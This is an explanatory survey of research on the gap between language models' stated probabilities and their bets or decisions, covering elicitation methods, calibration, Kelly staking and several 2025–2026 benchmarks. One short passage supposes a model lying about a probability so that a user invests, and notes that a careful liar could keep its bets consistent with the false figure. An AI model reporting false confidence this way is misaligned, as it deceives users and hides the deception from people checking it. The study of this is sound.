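# When language models' stated beliefs and their bets or decisions disagree

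## Stated probabilities, bets and how the two can disagree

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can express uncertainty about an event by stating a probability. They can also express it through their choices, when offered a bet on the event or another decision whose best option depends on how likely the event is. These choices are sometimes inconsistent with the probabilities the models state. Researchers call this mismatch a belief-action gap, or sometimes an action-belief gap, and most of the work measuring it dates from late 2025 and 2026.

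In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave several models an imaginary $100 to bet in a market on whether a fair coin would land heads. The market price of heads was 0.25, so a dollar bet on heads would return four dollars if the coin landed heads. To maximise expected winnings, a bettor should put the whole $100 on heads, which returns $400 half the time, for an average profit of $100. Putting the $100 on tails, at a price of 0.75, would lose $33 on average. A model that gave heads a probability of one half and then bet on tails would be contradicting the probability it had stated. Most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases like this one. On real forecasting questions, though, none of the seven models tested bet on the side favoured by its own earlier probability more than 79% of the time.

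### Three ways to get a number out of a model

"Elicited confidence" means any measure of how sure a model is. Pal and colleagues used three such measures, all common in earlier research.

The simplest way to get a model's probability is to ask for it. A prompt might be: "Will the bill pass this year? Reason as long as you like, then finish with your probability as a number between 0 and 1." The number the model gives is its stated probability. Pal and colleagues then asked the model to repeat only that number, so that the format would be reliable.

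Another method skips the writing. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. So the prompt can be: "Will the bill pass this year? Answer only T for true or F for false." The researcher then reads off how much probability the model puts on T and on F, and calculates

confidence = P(T) / (P(T) + P(F)).

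If a model puts 0.48 on T, 0.32 on F and the remaining 0.20 on tokens that are not answers, the confidence is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60. This method only works if the researcher can see the token probabilities, which companies do not always provide. But it can still give a figure when models refuse to write one. When Pal and colleagues asked for written probabilities of diabetes based on patient data, the models often declined, so the researchers used T and F instead.

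The third method measures a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer. The prompt is an ordinary question, along the lines of "Which sport other than football did Jim Brown excel at in college? End with your final answer." Pal and colleagues asked a model such a question 100 times at temperature 1, which lets the answers vary. They also took one answer at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and had a second model, GPT-4.1-nano, judge how many of the 100 samples agreed with that answer. If 83 agree, the confidence is 0.83.

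These three numbers may not agree. A written probability is text the model generates, a token probability is the probability the model assigns to one possible next token, and the share of agreeing answers measures how often the model behaves a certain way. A study that reports a gap between "belief" and action therefore has to specify which number it took as the belief.

### Calibration

Researchers usually judge stated probabilities by comparing them with what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise at other confidence levels. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a forecaster is from this. To compute it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins by confidence and find the absolute difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of forecasts that came true. The ECE is the average of these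 differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Suppose a model makes 60 forecasts at 70%, of which 42 come true, and 40 forecasts at 90%, of which 30 come true. The difference is 0 in the first bin and 0.15 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, scored four models on the tournament's 104 matches. The expected calibration error for each model's most likely outcome, calculated with ten bins, was 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.097 for Grok in its Expert mode, 0.111 for GPT-5.5 and 0.116 for Claude Opus 4.8. All four models were underconfident, as their favourites won more often than the stated probabilities implied. That was partly luck, because favourites in this World Cup also did better than the betting odds implied.

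The choice of elicitation method can matter more than differences of that size. Among the older models that Pal and colleagues tested, the average ECE was 0.428 for token probabilities, 0.127 for written numbers and 0.117 for repeated sampling. This ranking is rough because the averages cover different sets of models; they did not use repeated sampling on the closed models because of the cost. Still, 0.428 is a very large error, and it matters for any comparison between actions and token probabilities.

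Calibration measures how well a model's stated probabilities match actual outcomes. To find out whether those probabilities have any connection to what the model does, researchers also need to compare them with a choice the model makes.

### Why a bet can stand in for a belief

Philosophers and statisticians worked out the connection between belief and betting long before language models existed. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that a degree of belief is roughly the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it, and that the odds a person accepts are a sound but inexact measure of it. In 1937, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a ticket worth 1 if the event happens. Both saw that someone whose prices break the rules of probability would accept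 a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Leonard Savage started from choices alone in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that a person whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms chooses as though maximising expected utility.

Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action a, it is the sum over all possible states of the world of

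(probability of the state) × (utility of taking a in that state).

The utility function describes how much the agent values each outcome, including its attitude to risk. The agent's action depends on both its beliefs and its utility function, so an observer who sees only the action cannot separate the two. For example, a homeowner might pay $300 a year to insure a $200,000 house against fire. If the homeowner cares only about expected money, the purchase implies a belief that the chance of a fire is at least 0.15% a year. But the homeowner may well think the chance is 0.1% and dread losing the house. Ramsey wanted to measure value and belief together because he knew that an extra pound matters less to the rich and that some people dislike betting.

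With people, researchers can at least assume that more money is better than less, and pay for accurate reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither step carries over easily to language models. There is little to justify assuming that a model has a particular utility function, and an experimenter can hardly offer it a credible payment. In their betting experiments, Pal and colleagues write the utility function into the prompt, telling the model to act as an expert trader who maximises a specified quantity. This replaces an assumption about the model's preferences with an assumption that it follows the instruction. That is arguably an improvement, but a model that understands its own probability and ignores the instruction will look inconsistent.

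### The betting rule

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scores models' forecasts against a prediction market. In its setup, a Yes contract costs q and pays $1 if an event happens, and a No contract costs 1 − q and pays $1 if it does not. The paper treats q as the market's probability for the event. Real bookmakers add a margin, which makes the probabilities implied by their odds add up to more than 1. In the World Cup odds that Ding and colleagues collected, the total for a match was about 1.05, and the margin had to be removed before the comparison.

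A stake of s dollars on Yes buys s/q contracts. The bettor gains s(1 − q)/q if the event happens and loses s if it does not. For a bettor whose probability is p,

expected profit on Yes = p × s(1 − q)/q − (1 − p) × s = s(p − q)/q.

This is positive exactly when p is above q. The same calculation for a bet on No gives s(q − p)/(1 − q), which is positive exactly when p is below q. So the bettor should take Yes if p is above the price and No if it is below, and has no reason to bet if the two are equal. A model that picks its side by this rule is directionally consistent, however much it stakes.

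How much to stake depends on the utility function. With linear utility every dollar counts the same, expected profit grows in proportion to the stake, and the bettor should put in everything, however thin the advantage. At p = 0.46 and q = 0.45 the whole $100 goes on Yes. With logarithmic utility, a doubling of wealth adds as much as a halving takes away, and ruin is infinitely bad. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of their wealth on Yes then wants to maximise

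p × ln(1 + fb) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f), where b = (1 − q)/q.

Here b is the profit per dollar staked on a winning bet. At the maximum, the slope with respect to f is zero, so pb/(1 + fb) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives (p − q)/(1 − q). For a bet on No, the fraction is (q − p)/q. Both are called the Kelly stake, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

Suppose a bettor has $100 and gives an event a probability of 0.60. If a Yes contract that pays $1 costs $0.45, the Kelly stake is 0.15/0.55 of the money, or $27.3 on Yes, which leaves the bettor with $133.3 if the event happens and $72.7 if it does not. If the Yes contract costs $0.70, the Kelly stake is 0.10/0.70 of the money, or $14.3 on No. The bettor still thinks Yes is more likely, but bets on No because a No contract costs $0.30 and has a 40% chance of paying $1. A bet against the likelier outcome is therefore not in itself inconsistent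 with the bettor's stated probability, because whether it is consistent depends on the price.

The World Cup matches provide real bets of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 placed 58% of its 73 bets on an outcome other than the market's favourite. Ding and colleagues describe the larger of these as "value" plays, meaning bets on outcomes the model considered underpriced. Claude lost 18% of what it staked. The loss counts against its judgement of the matches, but each bet could still have been consistent with the probabilities Claude gave with it.

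The size of a bet is harder to interpret than its side. The Kelly formula treats p as the true probability, and *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) notes that it can lead to stakes that are much too large when p is only an estimate. For this reason, traders commonly bet a fraction of the Kelly amount, and the automated trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) bets a quarter of it. In the first case above, a quarter of the Kelly stake is $6.8. An observer who took that for a full Kelly bet would infer a probability of about 0.49, when the bettor's actual probability was 0.60. Both probabilities would lead to a bet on the same side.

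Prompts can also introduce errors. The logarithmic version of the coin prompt in Pal and colleagues includes two worked examples. In the second, the bettor's probability is 0.15 and the price is 0.25. The prompt gives the Kelly bet as $13.3 on No, but the formula gives 0.10/0.25 of $100, or $40. A model that imitated the example would have bet on No when it should, but staked the wrong amount.

### Decision thresholds

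Many decisions come as a single offer to take or leave. Suppose a bet wins r dollars if the event happens and loses 1 dollar if it does not. Its expected profit is pr − (1 − p), which is above zero when

p > 1/(r + 1).

That value is the decision threshold, the probability above which accepting is the better choice. For a bet at 2:1 odds, it is one third. The market price q in the previous section is also a decision threshold, because substituting r = (1 − q)/q into the formula gives q.

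The same idea applies to choices that don't involve money. One task in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. If missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, testing is better when 2p exceeds 1 − p, where p is the probability of disease, so the threshold is again one third. Smolin and Wilder give a model this decision in three wordings, as an explicit 33% cut-off, as a statement of how much worse one error is than the other, and as a bet at 2:1. An agent that maximises expected utility should give the same answer to all three, so a different answer suggests that the wording, or framing, affected the decision.

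They also give a hypothetical example of a gap, in which a model puts an event at 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2:1. The bet breaks even at a probability of one third, so refusing it is a mistake if the bettor has linear utility or the stake is small compared with their wealth. But a bettor with logarithmic utility and the same 60% belief would be right to refuse if the bet put three quarters of their money at risk.

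### What counts as a belief-action gap

A belief-action gap is a mismatch between the action a model takes and the action that its elicited confidence would justify. Pal and colleagues define it as the extent to which a model's actions are inconsistent or irrational given the confidence measured in the same setting. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a quantity calculated from the model's decoded belief and inferred preferences. The gap is large when the model's action differs strongly from the best action given that belief and those preferences. The paper separates this gap from the value of learning the true state, so an agent can be very uncertain and still act in line with its uncertainty.

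The timing of the two measurements affects how to interpret a gap between them. Ding and colleagues had each model give its probabilities and its stake in one reply, so the model could adjust one to match the other. Yamin and colleagues asked for the belief and the decision in separate context windows (the text a model has available when it answers), because studies of people have found that stating a belief can change the decision that follows. The betting prompt in Pal and colleagues also introduces the market price and tells the model to form an estimate before it bets. A sensible forecaster might move its estimate towards the price on seeing it. Moving part of the way would reduce the right stake but wouldn't change the right side to bet on, which is another reason to check the direction of a bet before its size.

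Three other failings are easy to confuse with a belief-action gap.

| Failing | What does not match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | Confidence and choice | A model gives an event 60%, then bets on No when Yes costs 0.45. |
| Poor calibration | Confidence and outcomes | A model gives 60% to each of 100 events, and 35 of them happen. |
| Contradictory probabilities | One stated probability and another | A model gives 60% to a bill passing and 55% to the same bill failing. |
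| Lying | What the model writes and what it takes to be true, with the aim of misleading | A model acts on a 20% chance of success but writes 60% so that the user will invest. |

A model can have any of these without the others. As Yamin and colleagues put it, a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. A bettor who acts on such beliefs loses money, but the bets still match the beliefs. Contradictory probabilities are a fault in the model's answers, and they can be detected before it makes any choice. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke the rules of probability in this way and that their systematic errors resembled those of people. Such contradictions make a gap between beliefs and actions harder to define, because an action that fits the 60% in the bill example will conflict with the 55%.

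Lying is the most serious of the four and the hardest to establish. A model that lies about a probability and then acts on what it takes to be true will show a gap, but a gap can also arise when largely separate processes produce the written number and the action. Yamin and colleagues suggest that later training, such as fine-tuning on people's preferences, could teach a model to write distorted probabilities. This would produce a gap without any intent to mislead. A model that lies carefully could also place bets that match its false number, and comparing the two would then show no gap.

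## Betting experiments on forecasting questions

The 79% figure comes from an experiment on three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Pal and colleagues published it in November 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. All seven models are now well behind the best available, so the results may not hold for current ones.

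The questions came from Metaculus, a website that collects people's probability forecasts on subjects such as politics, science and technology. The researchers chose 366 questions that opened after 1 January 2025, the latest date covered by any of the models' training data, and had at least 100 forecasters. The prompt presented the crowd's forecast as a "market price".

Each model first gave its probability for a question, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers recorded both a written number and a token probability. They then gave the model $100, told it that the market probability of Yes was 0.454, and required it to bet. One version of the prompt asked for the best bet under linear utility, and the other asked for the best bet under logarithmic utility. Comparing each measure of confidence with each bet gave four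 tests of a model's consistency.

The models first bet on a simple coin toss, where the right bet under logarithmic utility is $33.3 on heads. Most of them passed, so a general inability to follow the instructions or do the arithmetic cannot explain the results on the Metaculus questions.

### Distance from the optimal bet

Pal and colleagues first measured the distance between each bet and the optimal bet given the model's elicited confidence. If bets on Yes count as positive and bets on No as negative, every bet lies between −100 and 100, and the distance between two bets ranges from 0 to 200. For example, if the optimal bet is $27 on Yes and the model bets $20 on No, the distance is 47.

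The researchers compared the models with two simple bettors, one that never bets and one that gives every event a probability of 50% and bets optimally on that basis. Under logarithmic utility, most of the models were further than either bettor from the bets that were optimal given the model's own probabilities. This was true whether the researchers took those probabilities from written numbers or from token probabilities.

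A model can do badly on this measure just by betting too much, even when it picks the right side. Suppose the Kelly stake is $10 on Yes. A model that bets $25 on Yes is $15 away from the optimum, while a bettor who never bets is only $10 away. Kelly stakes are small whenever the probability is near the price, so a model that tends to bet round sums like $25 or $50 will often score worse than the bettor who never bets.

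The measure is easier to interpret under linear utility because the optimal bet is always the full $100 on one side. A model that never bets therefore has an average distance of 100. For a model that always bets the full $100, the average distance is 200 times the share of questions on which it picks the wrong side. If it picks the right side 79% of the time, its average distance is 42.

The mistaken Kelly example in the coin prompt also gets only the size of the bet wrong, so it could not make a model look directionally inconsistent. The printed Metaculus prompt does not contain the mistake. Its one worked example, with a belief of 0.554 and a price of 0.454, gives the correct stake of $18.3 on Yes.

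### Betting on the wrong side

Pal and colleagues also checked which side each model took, ignoring bet size, to separate bad sizing from bad choices. The highest match rate for any model, under either utility function and with either measure of confidence, was 79%. The GPT models bet on the wrong side in most cases.

The paper counts a bet as consistent if it is on the side where the market offers better odds than the model's belief implies, so "wrong side" here is relative to the price. A model can therefore consistently bet on an outsider it considers underpriced, even if it expects the outsider to lose. The paper sometimes describes the failure as betting against the side a model believes in, which could wrongly suggest that the researchers compared each probability with 50%.

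Picking sides by coin toss would match a model's stated probabilities half the time, so the GPT result is worse than random. Something must have pushed those models' bets away from their probabilities, and a habit of betting on the likelier outcome could have done so. Suppose a model's probabilities are closer to 0.50 than the crowd's, so that it gives 0.70 to an event priced at 0.80 and 0.20 to an event priced at 0.10. By its own probabilities, the better bets are No on the first and Yes on the second. A model that bets on whichever outcome it thinks likelier will choose Yes on the first and No on the second, which is the worse side both times.

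This is a conjecture, but it fits two other results. The bettor who gives everything 50% always takes the cheaper side. Cautious probabilities also favor that side, which may be why this bettor came so close to the models' optimal bets. The coin toss would not reveal the habit either, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. A better warm-up would be a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with heads priced at 0.70. A model that understands the task should bet on tails.

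### How much could be noise

Even a model with one stable belief would show some disagreement between its stated probabilities and its bets. Suppose the stated probability and the estimate behind the bet each equal that belief plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the belief is close to the price, the two will often fall on opposite sides of the price.

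| Distance of the belief from the price | Chance that one measurement is on the wrong side | Chance that the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 4% |

If the model's belief were 0.02 from the price, it would look inconsistent 45% of the time, almost as often as if it bet at random. These mistakes would cost it very little because the edge is so small, but the match rate counts each one the same as a bet on the wrong side with an edge of 0.30. The prompt added to the problem by requiring a bet even when a sensible trader would pass for lack of a clear edge. A match rate of 79% could therefore be quite good if the model mostly agreed with the crowd, and quite bad if it often disagreed strongly.

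Noise of this kind has a limit, however. Let x be the chance that the stated probability falls on the wrong side of the price, and y the chance that the bet does. The chance that they disagree is

x(1 − y) + y(1 − x) = ½ − ½(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y).

If two measurements of a shared belief have independent noise and each is on the right side at least half the time, the chance that they disagree is at most 50%. With 366 questions, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 2.6 percentage points. Independent noise could therefore produce a mismatch rate slightly above 50% by luck, but a rate much above 55% would need another explanation.

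The right side to bet on is the same under both utility functions, so each question gives two measurements of which side a model prefers. Pal and colleagues report a correlation of around 85–90% between the two and conclude that the models bet consistently, though their bets do not fit their elicited confidences.

If that means about 90% agreement, the bets cannot be very noisy, because two bets that each had a 5% chance of landing on the wrong side would agree about 90% of the time. Such a bet would match the stated probability only 79% of the time if the stated probability were on the wrong side about 18% of the time. Noise could therefore still explain the best result, if most of it was in the stated probabilities. It explains the GPT models' results much less well.

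High agreement between the bets doesn't show that they reflect a belief. A model that always bet on Yes, or always backed the favourite, would make matching bets on every question. Both prompts also show the same price, so any effect it has on a model's estimate would appear in both bets. The printed prompt's only worked example is a bet on Yes, which might encourage more Yes bets. To rule these habits out, researchers could swap Yes and No in the wording of each question and see whether the bets swap too.

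### The price in the prompt

The more serious objection is that the models' estimates may have changed between the two measurements. The betting prompt shows the price and requests a new estimate, but doesn't tell the model to use its earlier probability. Suppose a model first gives the revenue question a probability of 0.40. After seeing a price of 0.454, it revises its estimate to 0.50 and bets on Yes. The bet matches its current estimate, but the study would count it as inconsistent.

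The new estimate has to cross the price to have this effect, so moving towards the crowd's forecast is not enough. It could cross if the price led the model to reason differently, for example by searching for reasons why so many people consider the event possible, or if the model's reasoning varied a lot between attempts.

The prompt's description of the market also affects what a bet shows about a model's belief. According to the first version of the paper, the prompt stresses that the market is "fair and arbitrage-free". The prompt printed in the revised version says that payouts match the stated probabilities, but that the market is inefficient and may not reflect the true odds. The earlier phrase may refer only to the payouts. But if a model took it to mean that the market price was right, it would have no reason to prefer either side, and since it had to bet on one, its choice would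 reveal nothing about its original belief.

A simple way to test this objection would be to ask for the model's probability again after it has seen the price and before it bets. If the bet matched the second probability but not the first, the inconsistency would be between the two stated probabilities. If it matched neither, the evidence for a gap between belief and action would be much stronger. Ding and colleagues avoided the problem of a changing estimate in their World Cup study by asking for probabilities and stakes together. Wording a decision as a bet may also change behaviour by itself, perhaps through risk aversion, although Smolin and Wilder found framing effects largely absent in the strongest models.

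Pal and colleagues accept that their methods of eliciting confidence may be partly responsible for the mismatch, and they doubt that a model necessarily has one fixed confidence that it uses when it acts. Their experiment does show that, for these seven models, a probability obtained in one prompt was a poor predictor of which side the model would take in another, which is useful to know when building a trading agent. It is weaker evidence that the models bet against what they believed at the time.

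They also used 127 resolved Metaculus questions to test whether models that forecast better were more consistent. Across this and their other experiments, consistency rose moderately with task performance, but good calibration did not predict consistency well. These patterns are rough because they come from only seven models.

### Stakes that track accuracy

A model's bets can be informative even if nobody asks it for a probability. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models predict whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. The predictors were Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, the last two in their "thinking" modes. Six models had already answered 100 questions on topics such as prime numbers and simple equations. The predictors made a separate prediction for each model on each question, after seeing the question and a short description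 of the model that left out its brand name.

In half the runs, the predictors also bet a fictional currency called LLMCoin. They started with 1,000,000 coins and could stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Their total stakes in a round could not exceed their bankroll. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the predictors learned the results after each round. With three runs per predictor, this produced 5,400 bets.

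| Coins staked | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only 2 of the 170 largest bets lost. The predictors staked more when they were more likely to be right, so their stakes gave information that a yes or no answer would have left out. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference too small for a pilot of this size to establish (p = 0.089).

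The overall pattern probably exaggerates how well the predictors could judge which of their predictions were more likely to be right. Their bankrolls grew from 1 million coins to an average of 4.3 million by the start of the last round, so they could place larger bets. Their accuracy also rose, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Large bets would therefore be right more often even if the predictors had spread their coins evenly within each round. Qwen had the opposite effect on the pattern in one opening round, when it staked a single coin on every prediction. Those 150 bets make up about a sixth of the smallest category and don't show which predictions Qwen was surer of.

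Much of what the predictors learned may also have been about the answering models rather than the questions. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 38% correctly and Gemma 2 2B 22%. A rule that always predicted the four strong models would be right and the two weak ones wrong would have been 86% accurate. Neither the differences between models nor the growing bankrolls can explain 168 correct bets out of 170, so the predictors must have recognised some especially safe cases.

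These results don't conflict with the Metaculus ones. Todasco compared stakes with outcomes and did not separately ask for probabilities, so the study cannot show whether a model's stakes agreed with the probabilities it would have stated. The task was also easier because the bets were at even odds, so a model could always pick the better side by backing the outcome it thought likelier. That approach can fail on Metaculus questions priced at 0.80 or 0.10.

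The stakes also worked better as a ranking than as probabilities. At even odds, the Kelly stake on a single bet is 2p − 1 of the bankroll, where p is the probability of winning. A stake of 1,000 coins out of a million would then imply a probability of 50.05%, yet predictions with stakes that small were right 74% of the time. This is partly because the bankroll had to be divided among 150 bets, which forces most stakes down. Anyone using such stakes to measure confidence would need to convert them to probabilities based on how often bets of each size win.

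### When a rule places the bet

Another way to connect forecasts with money is to take the choice of bet away from the model. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* does this in Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects forecasts on events from the prediction market Kalshi. The paper evaluates 23 models on 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. For every market within an event, the model gives a probability p and a fixed rule spends $1. If a Yes contract costs q₁ and a No contract costs q₂, the rule buys Yes when

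p/q₁ ≥ (1 − p)/q₂

and No otherwise. Both sides of the inequality are the expected payout per dollar, so the rule always chooses the better of the two bets according to the model's own forecast. A belief-action gap is impossible here, and the returns show what perfectly obedient betting on these forecasts would have earned.

Betting on the forecasts of any of the five models that the paper highlights would have lost money on average. GPT-5 did best, returning $0.943 for each dollar bet, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at $0.909, Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.883, Grok 4 at $0.864 and Llama 4 Scout at $0.805. A baseline that used the market's own probabilities as its forecasts returned $0.899. The 95% intervals for GPT-5 and the baseline overlap, so even GPT-5's advantage over the market is uncertain.

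Part of the loss comes from the rule that a bet must be placed on every market. Prices for Yes and No can add up to more than $1, and then both bets may have an expected loss. If both contracts cost $0.52 and the model thinks the event is 50% likely, each returns about $0.96 on average per dollar bet. A person who trusted that forecast would not bet on either.

Accurate forecasts did not guarantee high returns. On the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187. Grok 4 ranked second among the five models at 0.189 but fourth on returns. Profit depends on where a forecast differs from the market price and whether the forecast is closer to the truth in those cases. It is a poor measure of consistency because consistent and inconsistent bettors alike may lose money.

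Prophet Arena shows its models current market prices and recent news before they forecast. If the models then chose their own bets from the same information, the objection to the Metaculus experiment would no longer apply, because they would see the price both when forecasting and when betting. The side the rule bets on would be the correct one to compare with the models' choices.

### Current models with money to manage

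Two benchmarks from 2026 had newer models both make the forecasts and set the stakes. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), models bet throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, with historical data, real bookmakers' odds and a computer for building statistical models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 each played the season five times. Their goal was to maximize the bankroll's long-run growth rate, which the Kelly formula is designed to do.

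Every model lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost 7.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 11.2% and Kimi K2.5 89.6%, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The main cause was bad forecasting. Grady and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with the bookmakers' using log loss, which penalises a forecaster more the lower the probability it gave to what happened. All five models forecast worse than the bookmakers on the bets they placed, and the models whose forecasts were furthest behind also lost the most money.

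The most common failure was that the models reasoned about one way of betting and then bet differently. Nearly all of them discussed Kelly staking, but in 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly stake, but it repeatedly made errors in formatting its commands, so its betting program never called the function. At the end of that run, it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

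This gap is between a plan and an action, and its cause is more ordinary than the Metaculus experiment might suggest. Kimi's final bet shows almost nothing about how likely it thought a Burnley win was. When a model acts through hundreds of commands, an observer has to rule out such accidents before treating a stake as evidence of belief.

Some bets also departed from the language models' own views because the models had been told to set those views aside. The season had already happened, so a model might remember the results from its training data. Grady and colleagues therefore told the models to follow a systematic strategy and not intuition, or lose their bankroll. In one run, GPT-5.4 noted in its reasoning that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but it followed its statistical model's recommendation instead. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes judged its statistical model's apparent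 edge implausible and followed it anyway.

Each match therefore had two probabilities, the statistical model's output and the language model's own opinion of it, and a researcher could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they used. Another GPT-5.4 run concluded that its forecasts could not beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season. Those stakes were far too small given the forecasts, but sensible for a bettor that no longer trusted them.

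*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the prediction market Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. From February, the models could also trade on Polymarket, another prediction market. The six were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Grok 4. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8%. Their average loss was 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for a shorter period and chose their own markets.

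The instructions in Prediction Arena are close to the betting rule. They suggest that a model calculate the true probability of the event, work out its expected profit after fees and trade only if this is positive. They also include a step for checking which side of the contract wins under which conditions, to prevent trades in the wrong direction. Mixing up Yes and No could plausibly cause some mismatches in any betting experiment, and it would be hard to tell such a mix-up from a real conflict between belief and action without reading the model's reasoning.

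Zhang and colleagues judge the models mainly by their returns, the share of their trades that made money and their largest losses. These measures don't show whether each trade followed from a probability estimate. The trades themselves would also be hard to use for that purpose, because the prompt gives the models two ways to make money, betting on the outcome and trading on price changes. A model that thinks an event is 30% likely could sensibly buy Yes at $0.40 if it expects to sell at $0.50 the next day, even though the purchase would look like a mistake if judged only against its 30% estimate.

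## Experiments on searching, giving way, buying and exploring

Pal and colleagues also tested the same seven models in two experiments that do not require a utility function. The only assumption is that a model should look for help more often, and give up its answer more readily, when it is less sure. This is a form of monotonicity, which means that an action does not become less likely as the belief favouring it rises.

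### Searching when unsure

The search experiment used 400 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII approved for Christians in 1592. A model first answered each question from memory, and the researchers measured its confidence in that answer, both as a written number and as a token probability. In a separate conversation, they asked the same question but offered a search tool that would reliably give correct answers. They told the model to use the tool only if it was unsure, and recorded whether it answered or searched.

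"Unsure" has no exact meaning, so one model might reasonably search whenever its confidence is below 90% and another only below 50%. Pal and colleagues therefore scored the order of the choices and ignored the level of confidence at which a model began to search. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the answers by confidence and divide them into ten bins of equal size, which here means 40 questions each.
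2. In each bin, find the share of questions that the model answered without searching.
3. Rank the bins by confidence and again by that share, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If no two bins tie, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a bin's two ranks and n is the number of bins. A model that searches less in every successive bin scores +1, and one that searches more in every successive bin scores −1. If two neighbouring bins swap places in an otherwise perfect order, Σd² is 2 and the score is 0.988.

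Most scores were positive but well below +1. Mistral Small's written confidence and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relation to when those models searched. Pal and colleagues also found that models often failed to search even when their elicited confidence was close to zero. That would be a striking failure if the confidence came from written numbers, but less so if it came from token probabilities, which were so badly calibrated in this study that a value near zero need not mean the answer was probably wrong.

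### What the score can miss

A rank correlation over ten bins is a coarse measure because it does not measure how much the behaviour changes. If one model answers 4 of the 40 questions from memory in its least confident bin, and 4 more in each bin after that, it scores +1. A model that answers 31 in its least confident bin, and one more in each bin after that, also scores +1, although it rarely searches.

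Chance also has a large effect. With 40 questions in a bin, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, enough to reorder neighbouring bins. Even if confidence and searching were unrelated, a score over ten bins would fall outside ±0.65 about one time in twenty.

The score also penalises the sensible policy of always searching when confidence is below a fixed threshold and never searching when it is above. If the threshold falls exactly in the middle, the model searches on every question in the five least confident bins and on none in the other five. The bins in each half then tie, and with the usual treatment of ties the correlation is 0.87. If the model searches only in the least confident bin, the correlation is 0.52. Both policies satisfy monotonicity completely, so a score of 0.5 or 0.8 is not by itself evidence of a belief-action gap.

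Fixing the payoffs lets researchers test whether a model's decisions match the level of its stated confidence as well as the order. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining to answer earns nothing. A model should then answer only if its confidence is above k/(1 + k), which is 90% when the penalty is 9 points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when the penalties were high. They lost far more than they would have by declining whenever their own written confidence was below the threshold, so the written numbers contained useful information that the models did not use. This is stronger evidence of a gap between stated confidence and decisions than a middling rank correlation, because the payoffs determine when a model should decline to answer.

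### Giving way to a user

In the other experiment, a model answered a question and the user replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". Pal and colleagues counted the model as sticking if it repeated its answer and as deferring otherwise. They calculated the score as before, using the share of answers in each confidence bin that the model stuck to.

The questions came from four datasets. Code Execution asks for the output of short programs, SimpleQA for brief facts, GPQA for answers to graduate-level science questions and GSM-Symbolic for solutions to school maths problems. These are the scores based on token probabilities:

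| Model | Code Execution | SimpleQA | GPQA | GSM-Symbolic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.903 | 0.964 | 0.758 | 0.891 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.903 | 0.821 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.891 | 0.224 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
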